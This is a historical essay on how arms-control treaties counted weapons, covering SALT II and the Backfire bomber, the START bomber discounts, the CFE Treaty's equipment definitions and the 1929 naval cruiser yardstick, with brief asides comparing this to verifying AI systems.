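The treaty also limited each bomber's load. No bomber of an existing type could be equipped for more than 20 long-range cruise missiles, and the average across all of a side's bombers equipped for these missiles could not exceed 28. The second limit mattered only for future aircraft. A state with 50 old bombers carrying 20 missiles each could have added 50 new ones carrying 36 each, for an average of exactly 28. Even with existing types, the 120 places open only to bombers allowed 2,400 cruise missiles.

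To apply these limits, each side had to tell from satellite images which bombers were equipped for cruise missiles. Under the negotiators' version of the type rule, if a type of bomber was equipped for long-range cruise missiles, every plane of that type counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences", the treaty's term for visible features showing that a plane cannot perform a given mission. For heavy bombers already in service, the parties accepted any external difference that set the cruise-missile carriers apart. The Soviet Union also promised to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers, so that they visibly could not serve as heavy bombers.

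### The quarrel over the Backfire

Defining heavy bombers caused more trouble than counting them. The Soviet Tu-22M, a swing-wing bomber that NATO called the Backfire, entered service in 1974. The Soviet side called it a medium-range aircraft, outside the treaty, but American negotiators wanted to count it as a heavy bomber. The Backfire's status and cruise missiles were the two major issues left unresolved after the Vladivostok meeting of 1974, according to a history of the talks published by the Federation of American Scientists.

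The answer seemed to depend on how far the plane could fly, and US agencies disagreed about that. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* reports that in 1976 the US Air Force estimated its range at 5,400 nautical miles, enough to reach the continental United States, while the CIA and the State Department estimated between 3,525 and 4,150. Analysts could measure the aircraft in satellite photographs and work out how much space it had for fuel, but they had to make assumptions about its engines and how its crew would fly it. One intelligence officer wrote that "the answers one gets are determined to a large extent by the assumptions". After the Cold War, the true range was found to be 3,700 nautical miles, near the low end of the CIA's estimate.

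Even the true figure would not have ended the argument. A Backfire could have hit targets in the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way from a base closer to America. Every Backfire that analysts had seen by 1976 had a refuelling probe, but the Soviet Union had few tankers and based the planes for attacks on Europe and ships. The Air Force described what the plane could do in favourable conditions, while the CIA gave more weight to how the Soviet Union seemed likely to use it.

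When the Soviet Union signed, it declared 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers, 254 more than the ceiling of 2,250 would allow. By mid-1979 it had also built 131 Backfires, according to the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983). Counting them would have raised the excess to 385, and the excess would have grown with each year's production.

The two leaders settled the matter outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not build it faster than it already did. He confirmed aloud that this meant no more than 30 a year. The Soviet side also agreed to leave off the refuelling probes. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty. START I also left out the Backfire, which the Soviet Union dealt with in a separate declaration.

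In effect, the negotiators stopped arguing about range and limited yearly production, which they could count. American analysts checked the promise using satellite images of the factory, test centres and airfields from each June and July. They found 122 new Backfires in four years, an average of 30.5 a year against the promised 30, with no more than 31 in any one year. Three years earlier, the highest American estimate of the plane's range had been about 50% higher than the lowest.

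### START I: ten, eight or one

START I limited warheads, so its negotiators had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, acknowledges that the rules had the effect of "discounting" bomber weapons. It describes a warhead in the treaty as a unit of account, separate from any physical object.

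| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted per cruise-missile bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Number of bombers that get this rate | 150 | 180 |
| Most cruise missiles a bomber may be equipped for | 20 | 16 |
| Weapons the discount could leave uncounted | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Warheads counted for any other nuclear bomber | 1 | 1 |

The American rate was higher because American bombers carried more missiles. The negotiators let the Soviet Union count more bombers at its lower rate, so that each side could leave roughly the same number of weapons uncounted.

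The discount applied only to the first 150 or 180 bombers. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles that any plane of its type and variant was equipped to carry. The 151st American bomber would have counted as 12 warheads if it was a B-52G and 20 if it was a B-52H. This compromise was meant to ease Soviet worries that the basic rule undercounted American cruise missiles.

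A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. That gave the United States a reason to keep its B-1 bombers in this category and the Soviet Union a reason to doubt that they belonged there. A legally binding letter attached to the treaty set out how the United States would show that the B-1 was not equipped for such missiles.

Suppose a state has 50 bombers, each able to carry 20 cruise missiles, and the American rates apply.

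| Way of counting | Total for the 50 bombers |
|---|---|
| START I | 500 |
| New START | 50 |
| Full capacity | 1,000 |
| Weapons aboard on an ordinary day in 2010 | 0 |

The same 50 aircraft would count as 50 under START I if they carried only bombs, but as 1,000 if they carried cruise missiles and were added to 150 other cruise-missile bombers. The count could therefore vary by a factor of twenty.

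### New START: one for everything

New START dropped these distinctions. It counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, although American and Russian bombers could carry between six and twenty weapons apiece. Pifer calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" and says it had a different rationale from the START I discount. Negotiators undercounted bombers in 1991 because they thought them less dangerous, while those in 2010 needed a number for planes that normally carried no weapons.

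Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, called the rule "fake" within days of its announcement. He pointed out that a base with 22 nuclear B-52s would count as 22 weapons even if its bunkers held hundreds. He also estimated how many warheads the rule would leave uncounted. *New START Treaty* (2010), a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives figures for a similar comparison.

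| Estimate from 2010 | Deployed warheads, including bomber weapons | Under New START's rule | Uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Kristensen | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| United States, Union of Concerned Scientists | 2,202 | 1,762 | 440 |
| Russia, Kristensen | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |
| Russia, Union of Concerned Scientists | 2,504 | 1,741 | 763 |

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Union of Concerned Scientists took its warhead numbers from the *Nuclear Notebook*, which Kristensen co-writes. The Russian figures are less certain, since Russia had not published its own count under the Moscow Treaty.

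The first official data under New START made the gap between American bomber weapons and the number counted look smaller. Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* estimates that the 2011 count included 144 American bombers, with 300 or fewer weapons at their bases. Each bomber counted as one warhead, so at most about 156 weapons went uncounted. The gap was this small partly because only about 60 of the 144 bombers had a nuclear mission. The others still had some nuclear equipment installed, so each added one warhead to the count even though no one planned to load it. Russia's count included 76 bombers.

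Christopher Ford (2010) calculated in *The "New START" Agreement* that the 60 American bombers with nuclear missions could carry 1,136 weapons, with 20 on each of 44 B-52s and 16 on each of 16 B-2s.

#### Was it fake?

The rule's defenders denied that it was a trick. Pifer pointed out that START I had also counted fewer weapons than bombers could carry, and that American policy had favoured lenient treatment of bombers for about 40 years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argued that the rule could be said to overcount, since an empty bomber still counted as one warhead. It undercounted only if weapons in storage at a bomber base were "deployed", and the two governments had never agreed on that. Satellites could still count the planes, and 15 years of START inspections had taught the Americans a lot about what Russian bombers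 could carry. Christopher Ford, who thought the White House was overselling the treaty's cuts, was not worried about the bombers either.

These are good answers to the claim that the rule was dangerous, but they are less convincing on Kristensen's other point, about missiles. START I had a separate limit on missile warheads, which restricted how far a state could use the room it saved on bombers to keep more warheads on missiles. New START dropped that limit. By Kristensen's figures, the United States would have had to remove 550 warheads to reach 1,550 under a full count, but only 100 under the bomber rule. It could keep the other 450, and these could be on missiles.

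But if the United States had needed to cut another 450 warheads, it would probably have moved many of them from its submarine missiles into storage, leaving more empty space on the missiles for the break-out that Russia had reason to fear. The lenient bomber count left more warheads in place but gave the United States less reason to create that space.

#### Who refused the real count?

American officials told Kristensen that the United States wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but that Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also reports that Russia refused, but is unsure why. It suggests that Russia may not have wanted inspectors at those bases, or may have wanted to keep treating the weapons there as not deployed.

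Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. As Kristensen noted, the parties could have counted each bomber as ten warheads, as START I did for American cruise-missile bombers, or as twelve, roughly a medium load, without inspecting the bombers under either rule. When reporters asked Ellen Tauscher, the US under secretary for arms control, to explain the choice, she changed the subject. The account of a Russian refusal comes from the American side, and both sides had something to gain from a low number. Russia may have cared more about limiting American break-out than about hiding its bunkers, while the United States had more bombers and could keep more warheads on its missiles.

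### What the discount bought

START I and New START both counted a bomber as carrying fewer weapons than it could, so a state that wanted more weapons used up the least of its warhead limit by adding them to bombers, which are slower than missiles. American negotiators had long intended this. Under START I, a state at its warhead limit could replace one ten-warhead missile with a B-52 carrying 20 cruise missiles. Under New START, it could replace ten missile warheads with ten bombers carrying up to 200 cruise missiles in total, as long as it stayed within its limit on missiles and bombers.

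As a result, the treaty's limit was less restrictive than it appeared. The White House presented 1,550 as a cut of 30 percent from the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200. Christopher Ford calculated that the United States could have put a single warhead on each of its 786 missiles, filled its 60 nuclear bombers and had 1,922 weapons ready, of which only 846 would have counted toward the limit. The two governments knew roughly what each other's bombers could carry, so the number was more likely to mislead the public than the military planners. They also broadly accepted, based on visible facts such as a bomber's speed, that it was a poor weapon for a surprise attack. It would be harder to reach a similar judgement about an AI system whose owner calls it defensive.

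## The treaty text on tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe

Throughout the talks on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), negotiators also argued about whether weapons were defensive. Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris in November 1990, 16 from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. It limited the heavy weapons they kept on land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each weapon counted as one regardless of its quality, so it mattered a great deal which weapons the treaty included.

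### Definitions by weight and calibre

The two alliances published conflicting tank counts before their talks opened in March 1989. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* (1989), a policy paper written during the negotiations, gives one reason. The Soviet count included NATO's Bradley infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers and have a cannon, but left out the Soviet Union's own infantry fighting vehicles.

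The negotiators settled such questions mostly with physical measurements. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defines five categories of treaty-limited equipment and divides armoured combat vehicles into three classes.

| Category | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn full circle |
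| Armoured combat vehicle: personnel carrier | Carries an infantry squad, usually with a weapon under 20 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicle: infantry fighting vehicle | Carries an infantry squad and has a cannon of at least 20 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicle: heavy armament | At least 6 tonnes unladen, with a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, and not in any class above |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 100 mm |
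| Combat aircraft | Armed and equipped to attack targets, plus reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions |
| Attack helicopter | Equipped for guided weapons, with a built-in system for aiming them |

Unladen weight leaves out fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, all of which can change from day to day. A state gained little by building a tank slightly too light to count as a battle tank, because it would count as a heavy armament combat vehicle, a class with a much lower ceiling. A 16-tonne tracked vehicle with a 105 mm gun, for example, would fall into that class.

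The negotiators also worried about future designs. The definitions of tanks and artillery each begin with a general description of the weapon's job. According to the State Department analysis in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), this description takes precedence over the measurements. If a state fielded a vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun, the other states could ask a joint commission to change the measurements to include it. The commission worked by consensus, so the vehicle's owner could block the change. The negotiators also agreed that the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle Italy was developing, would count as a tank once it entered service.

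In one case the negotiators used a weapon's quality to decide whether to count it. The Soviet Union had a 100 mm anti-tank gun that could also fire indirectly, at targets out of its crew's sight, as artillery does. It was inaccurate when used that way, so the negotiators left it out of the artillery count as a compromise.

The equipment was large, which made inspection easier. Inspectors had wide freedom to look around a base, but they could not enter structures with doors less than two metres wide, presumably because a tank would not fit through. The files of a trained AI model fit on a device small enough to carry by hand, so they could be kept in a building with doors of any width.

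### Ceilings and cuts

Each alliance had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to get down to its ceilings. No single country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined ceilings, a limit the negotiators called the sufficiency rule.

| Category | Ceiling per alliance | Ceiling per country |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
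| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The country ceilings applied to everyone, but the State Department expected them to affect only the Soviet Union.

The states exchanged figures on their holdings when they signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* gives the totals and the resulting cuts.

| Category | NATO: declared | NATO: to cut | Warsaw Pact: declared | Warsaw Pact: to cut |
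|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The two alliances declared 201,005 items. The Warsaw Pact had to give up 34,665 of them and NATO 12,914. NATO's cut was about 2,750 more than its ceilings required, because its members had set national limits that added up to less than those ceilings.

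The difference had been much larger in 1989, when NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 51,500 tanks in the treaty area. By the time the treaty was signed, East Germany had become part of a NATO country, and the Soviet Union had moved much equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

The treaty also limited where ground equipment could be kept. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks in the whole area, but only 7,500 in active units in a central zone covering Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Active units across the whole area could have no more than 16,500, so an alliance that wanted its full 20,000 had to keep at least 3,500 in fenced storage sites with at most three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before removing tanks from storage, except for a few sent out for maintenance. These rules may have done more to prevent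 a surprise attack than limits on tank quality would have, since a good tank is little use on the first day of a war if it is in storage far from the front. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they move too easily for such limits to be verified.

### What equal counting meant

The ceilings covered more than 240 types of equipment, including 24 types of tank, 55 of combat aircraft and over 100 of artillery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists both the T-34, a Soviet tank from the Second World War, and the American M-1. A MiG-15 from the early years of the Cold War counted as much as an F-15. The Backfire bomber, which SALT II had left out of its ceilings, also counted the same as these aircraft unless it belonged to the navy.

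The treaty counted a tank built in 1955 the same as one built in 1990, as Lippert (2024) points out in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*. He compares the American M1A1 with the Soviet T-72. The M1A1 had better aiming, thicker armour and thermal sights, which let a crew see by heat and which the T-72 lacked. These differences proved decisive in the Gulf War, a few months after the signing, but the treaty counted each as one tank. Combat aircraft varied even more. The A-10 attacks ground forces, the F-15A fights other aircraft and the F-111 is mainly a bomber, but all three counted the same.

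Lippert sees two advantages in plain counts, which are quick to do and need few subjective judgements. Sorting weapons into classes by quality would have required more such judgements, because most weapons improve gradually through many small upgrades, and any line between an old generation and a new one is partly arbitrary.

The treaty made a rough allowance for differences in quality among armoured combat vehicles. No more than 18,000 of an alliance's 30,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament vehicles. The remaining 12,000 had to be personnel carriers, which have lighter weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, another part of the State Department analysis, explains that these limits were meant to make mechanised forces less capable of attacking.

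The states told each other very little about how well their weapons performed. They had to give the name, gun calibre and unladen weight of each type of tank, but only the name of each type of aircraft. They did not have to disclose the thickness of a tank's armour or the range of an aircraft's radar.

### The list of existing types and the look-alikes

The negotiators applied the thresholds and listed the types in service that met them, so inspectors did not have to weigh every tank. For each listed type, the states exchanged photographs from the side, top and front, with a gauge marked in half-metres beside the vehicle.

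All models of a listed type counted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII* explains that "M-60" on the tank list, for example, covers the M-60A1 and the M-60A3. A state therefore could not leave out an upgraded tank by renaming it. When a new type or model entered service in the treaty area, its owner had to notify the other states, and the parties had to begin updating the list within 60 days. Updates did not count as amendments, so parliaments did not have to ratify them.

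Armoured vehicles were harder to list. Armies build command, radio and repair vehicles on the hulls of personnel carriers, and these can look much like the carriers from outside. The treaty called such vehicles "look-alikes" and did not limit them. To qualify as a look-alike, a vehicle had to share its hull with a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle, resemble it from outside, have no gun of 20 mm or more and be unable to carry an infantry squad. The American M113 alone had 21 types of look-alike.

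Any variant not on the look-alike list counted in full. The Soviet BTR-40 personnel carrier had one listed look-alike, a command post, so every other BTR-40 counted, even one that could no longer carry soldiers. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors who found a supposed look-alike could have its doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, but the hosts could cover sensitive equipment.

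Whether an MT-LB counted under the treaty depended on its interior. The Soviet Union had 10,200 of these light armoured vehicles and used most of them to tow anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit. Its negotiators wanted to exclude the MT-LB entirely, but NATO objected that it could carry troops and that some armies used it that way. The two sides agreed that an MT-LB would stop counting once its owner had removed the seats along the left side and welded ammunition racks in their place at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported that it had already done this to all but 1,300. The other 8,900 were therefore never counted, although they would have used up almost a third of the Warsaw Pact's ceiling for armoured combat vehicles.

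### The argument over combat aircraft

NATO did not want to limit aircraft at first, preferring to concentrate on equipment that could seize and hold ground. President George Bush changed the American position in May 1989, and NATO followed in July. The two sides then had to define "combat aircraft".

NATO wanted to define combat aircraft by capability, so that any aircraft able to fly and deliver weapons would count, while Soviet negotiators wanted to define them by the mission their owner had assigned. The Soviet negotiators proposed excluding interceptors, which shoot down other aircraft, and combat aircraft used for training. They argued that these had no offensive mission because they did not support ground forces, and preventing offensives was one of the treaty's main aims.

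Most NATO fighters, such as the F-16, could attack targets both in the air and on the ground, so the Soviet definition would have counted nearly all of them. By NATO's estimate, it would have excluded about 7,000 Soviet aircraft, including the modern MiG-31. The Heritage Foundation paper argued that interceptors could be fitted to attack ground targets in wartime. Even without such changes, they could shoot down NATO aircraft. NATO negotiators feared that a definition based on mission would create a "legal hiding place".

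The Soviet Union reassigned 500 land-based aircraft to its navy and argued that the treaty did not apply to naval forces. It wanted these aircraft to offset the ones on NATO's aircraft carriers, which the treaty did not cover. NATO negotiators replied that naval markings on a fighter were little indication of how its owner would use it. They also asked what would stop Moscow from transferring more.

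The sides also disagreed about the ceiling on combat aircraft. The Warsaw Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO's air forces, and the Soviet side wanted a limit that preserved this lead. Soviet negotiators said NATO could build up to the same number if it wanted equality. As late as September 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker said in an interview that the treaty might not cover combat aircraft. He then met Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze in New York, and by early October they had agreed on a limit of 5,150 for any one country, the least the Soviet High Command would accept. On 15 October the negotiators in Vienna agreed on 6,800 for each alliance. One country could therefore have 38 percent of the two alliances' combined limit, compared with 33 percent for tanks.

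The treaty largely adopted NATO's definition, so interceptors counted, as did the reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions of combat aircraft. In return, the Soviet side got two exceptions, each covering several hundred aircraft.

The first was a politically but not legally binding declaration that set a separate limit for naval combat aircraft permanently based on land. Each alliance could have 430 of these on top of its limit of 6,800, with no more than 400 in one country. In practice only the Soviet Union used the allowance. It could exclude most of the 500 aircraft it had transferred from the main limit, while NATO got a limit on further transfers.

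The other exception let each country remove up to 550 trainers from the count by stripping out their weapon mounts and aiming equipment and disabling the wiring. All the eligible models were older Warsaw Pact aircraft. NATO countries trained pilots in two-seat versions of modern fighters, which they considered too valuable to disarm. The Soviet Union alone could have used the rule to meet more than a third of the Warsaw Pact's required cut of 1,572 aircraft without scrapping any.

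### Tanks that belonged to the navy

The Soviet Union made a similar argument about ground equipment. The data it handed over at the signing left out more than 6,000 items because of the organisations that held them, including naval infantry, coastal defence units and the force that operated its nuclear missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments* reports that all 21 other signatories rejected this. The treaty's main counting rule covered every item in the area unless it fell under one of seven exceptions, such as those for museum pieces and equipment awaiting export, and none of these exempted a tank because it belonged to the navy.

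The dispute delayed ratification for several months. In June 1991 the Soviet Union conceded on the numbers without formally abandoning its reading of the treaty. It promised to cut a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery, matching what its naval infantry and coastal defence units had held at the signing. It also agreed that, with stated exceptions, land-based equipment would from then on count "irrespective of assignment". The missile force kept 1,701 personnel carriers outside the ceilings, under a separate cap.

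The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators said it was "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

### Why the treaty left out soldiers

For about 15 years before the CFE talks, the two alliances had tried and failed to agree on workable limits on troops. They put the question off again in 1990, mainly because the limits would be hard to verify. American negotiators thought counting troops could become impossible while armies were reorganising, shrinking or growing quickly. The two sides would also have had to decide whether to include reservists, naval infantry and troops in transit.

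NATO and the Soviet side also disagreed about whose troops to limit. In 1989 NATO proposed a ceiling of 275,000 for American and Soviet troops stationed on foreign soil in Europe. The Soviet side wanted a ceiling of 325,000 on all of an alliance's troops stationed abroad in Europe. NATO refused because it had more than 400,000 American, British, French and other allied troops defending West Germany.

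The signatories promised only not to increase their authorised peacetime personnel strength while talks continued. Only Germany accepted a numerical limit, agreeing to reduce its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years.

### Why NATO accepted equal counting

NATO's main fear was the number of Soviet tanks and guns. A US Senate report in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* says NATO had relied on nuclear weapons to compensate for the Soviet advantage in conventional arms. The treaty's preamble commits the parties to removing harmful disparities and, as a high priority, the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. Limiting the number of armoured vehicles makes a large offensive harder, even if many of them are old, because such an offensive needs thousands.

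Equal counting also suited NATO because it did not penalise the alliance for already having better equipment. A quality score, of the kind American analysts already used for the same forces, would have allowed NATO fewer weapons. If one M1A1 had counted as one and a half T-72s, a ceiling equal to 20,000 T-72s would have allowed NATO only 13,333 M1A1s. The Heritage Foundation paper argued in 1989 that equal numbers would greatly improve Western Europe's security as long as NATO kept its forces modern. It also warned that modernisation would be expensive, and that governments would have to pay for it just as the treaty made tensions appear to be easing.

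The cuts probably reduced military power by a smaller percentage than they reduced equipment, because a state could meet its obligations by scrapping its oldest equipment first. Removing 40 percent of the Warsaw Pact's tanks, for example, did not mean removing 40 percent of their fighting power. The treaty also let both sides replace old tanks with new ones, as long as the totals stayed within the limits.

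The Soviet Union's reasons for accepting are harder to explain. Most of the cuts fell on its side, and the treaty left out naval forces, which it had wanted to include because it thought NATO was stronger at sea. An encyclopedia entry, *CFE Treaty*, says this outcome would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The Warsaw Pact ended as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, four months after the signing. The Soviet Union may therefore have accepted equal counting more because its position in Europe was collapsing than because of the rule's merits.

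## Negotiating records of attempts to weight weapons by quality

Equal counting suited NATO in 1990 because it had the better tanks. Twice before, American officials had decided that a plain count would not serve their aims and had tried to account for quality as well. In 1929 they offered Britain a formula for comparing warships, known as the yardstick. In the 1970s some officials wanted to limit Soviet missiles by throw-weight instead of by number of launchers. Neither measure became the main unit of the treaty that followed.

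### Cruisers, and two kinds of ton

The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. Cruisers are smaller, faster ships that scout for the fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a state could have, and the navies were soon building cruisers as large as the treaty allowed.

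The three powers met at Geneva in 1927 to set a total tonnage. The United States wanted large, long-range cruisers because it had few overseas bases. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many cruisers that did not need to be large. The American delegation proposed a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons. Its naval delegate, Admiral Hilary Jones, calculated that the 70 or more cruisers Britain asked for would total 600,000 tons, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted 1991).

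The conference also had trouble with weight, which was supposed to be easy to measure. The Washington treaty used standard tons, which exclude a ship's fuel. At Geneva, British delegates revealed that they had measured their battleships in legend tons, an older British measure of a ship's weight, and that the true total was about 604,000 tons. Braisted notes that this put the three battle fleets closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans thought they had agreed to. The parties had been comparing weights under two definitions for five years.

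The talks collapsed in August. By early 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, including 23 heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, the type Britain most wanted to limit.

### Displacement, age and guns

In February 1929 Jones suggested to the State Department that a formula might value a light cruiser with 6-inch guns at a fraction of a heavy one. If each light ship counted for somewhat less than its tonnage, Britain's large fleet might fit under the same ceiling as America's smaller one. On 22 April Hugh Gibson, the American representative at the League of Nations' disarmament commission, proposed such a formula in a public speech he had prepared with President Herbert Hoover. According to Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, nobody had consulted the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the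 navy secretary.

Gibson had mentioned speed as well as age, weight and firepower, but in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), a telegram of 11 July, Secretary of State Henry Stimson proposed only displacement, guns and age. He thought that armour, speed and living conditions on board followed from these, and added that nobody expected the yardstick to be "a mathematical nicety". A fuller telegram he sent later that month, under the same title, took the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard and set the scrapping age at 20 years. The two governments would then have to settle only the discounts for age and gun size, which he left to naval experts and "a spirit of compromise".

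The version Jones gave the navy secretary in June was a simple product:

equivalent tons = displacement × age factor × gun factor

For a new heavy cruiser both factors are 1, so it counts as 10,000 tons. Jones took off two percent for each year of age, so a 20-year-old ship kept 60 percent of its value. The General Board thought it kept only 50 percent. Jones put the 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. He reasoned that crews loaded the smaller gun by hand and could fire it faster, so it delivered the same weight of shell, and that it was just as effective at normal battle ranges.

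The parties' disagreement over a ship's value at the end of its life, ten percentage points, may seem small. One example is a 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns, halfway to scrapping, assuming that it loses value at a constant rate and both parties accept Jones's figure for the gun.

| | Jones's ageing | The Board's ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Value left at 20 years | 60% | 50% |
| Value left at 10 years | 80% | 75% |
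| Gun factor | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Equivalent tons, one ship | 5,760 | 5,400 |
| Equivalent tons, 30 ships | 172,800 | 162,000 |

Over 30 ships the gap is 10,800 equivalent tons, more than one whole heavy cruiser.

A straight line is only one way to discount for age, and the Board used a curve instead. Its report of 1 August gave the age factor as 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K, where n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant supplied in a table. A ship loses no value until it is two years old, then loses value faster each year. If K is 972, the ship falls to 50 percent after 20 years, as it does on the straight line, but at ten years it still has 86 percent. The same cruiser then counts as about 6,190 tons, and 30 of them total about 13,000 tons more than Jones's figure instead of 10,800 less. The Board and Jones could therefore have agreed on every ship's tonnage, age, guns and value at the end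 of its life, and still have differed by about the tonnage of a heavy cruiser because of the shape of the curve.

### Why the Board called the factors subjective

The Board told the navy secretary in July that comparing the fighting value of different classes of ship was "unsound in principle", because a navy's strength depends on the tasks it gives to each class. If there had to be a formula, the Board wanted it to include only displacement and age, since anything more would lead to disagreement over values. It ranked plain tonnage within each category as the most dependable measure. It called both the age and gun factors subjective because they depended on chosen values, though age was at least easy to understand.

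Testimony to the Senate the following May contradicted Jones's assumption that the 6-inch and 8-inch guns delivered equal weights of shell. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of the hearings, lists four witnesses who favoured the 6-inch cruiser and 19 who favoured the 8-inch. Rear Admiral William Leahy, who ran the navy's ordnance bureau, said that an 8-inch shell weighed 260 pounds and a 6-inch shell 105. The smaller gun fired about twice as fast at short range and one and a half times as fast at long range. On those figures, it delivered 81 percent of the larger gun's weight of shell at short range and 61 percent at long range.

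A gun's value depended on range and visibility as well as shell weight. Navy Secretary Charles Adams thought the 6-inch ship was the better one inside 10,000 yards, which would make its gun factor greater than 1. Captain W. W. Smyth pointed out that beyond about 16,000 yards a 6-inch crew could not see its shells splash and so could not correct its aim, which would push the factor towards zero. Setting a single factor for the gun therefore requires a forecast of where and in what weather the ships will meet. Rear Admiral Samuel Robison offered part of that forecast when he said that five percent was a liberal allowance for fighting in fog.

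In 1929 Jones had rated the 6-inch gun almost as highly as the 8-inch, but in 1930 he told senators that the 8-inch cruiser was far superior for work in distant waters. He may have believed both, since he thought the smaller ship served Britain well because Britain had bases nearby. But each opinion also helped the American case at the time. During the bargaining over the yardstick, a high value for the 6-inch gun made the British fleet count for more and so justified a bigger American one. Once the number of heavy cruisers was at issue, stressing their superiority helped the American case.

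Although the two governments had agreed to use a yardstick, the Americans kept their values for it from the British. Stimson had originally planned for each navy to draw up its own yardstick and for the governments then to compare them. Instead, Braisted reports, Jones and the Board applied their values all summer without disclosing them. Braisted gives no reason, but it was probably because a British negotiator who knew the values could have worked out which fleet the Americans would accept and which of their own ships they privately thought were weak.

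### Half a light cruiser

In July Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald suggested that 18 heavy and 20 light American cruisers would equal 15 heavy and 45 light British ones. Stimson refused. In August MacDonald came down from 60 cruisers to 50, and by early September he had settled on a total of 339,000 tons. He would still accept no more than 18 American heavy cruisers, but the Board wanted 23 and later 21.

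On 11 September Hoover called the Board to the White House and had its secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley, apply the formula on the spot. Using displacement and age, Ghormley found that Britain's 50 cruisers equalled an American fleet of 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing Omaha-class light cruisers and five new light cruisers. When Hoover asked him to add the gun factor, the only change was that the five new light cruisers became four and a half.

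So the factor the admirals objected to most changed the result by half a light cruiser, or about 3,500 tons. The dispute with Britain was over three heavy cruisers, or 30,000 tons, and no exchange rate between American and British cruisers could settle it, because MacDonald's objection was about Japan. Price recounts that MacDonald feared Japan would claim 16 heavy cruisers, one more than Britain's 15, if the Americans had 23. If the Americans had 18, Japan might settle for 12 or 13.

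The meeting ended in confusion over whether the officers had endorsed the result. Hoover believed the Board had agreed that his figures amounted to parity, but when Adams brought a telegram saying so, the members said they had only confirmed the arithmetic. That evening, the Board endorsed a version with five new light cruisers. Stimson later recalled that Jones had dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

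### What the 1930 treaty kept

The London treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less, and it limited each class without using a formula. The United States could have 18 of the ships with the larger guns, and Britain could have 15. A ship's age affected only when a state could replace it, and every ton counted equally regardless of the ship's quality. Jones objected to the division because he wanted each navy to be free to use its tonnage as it liked.

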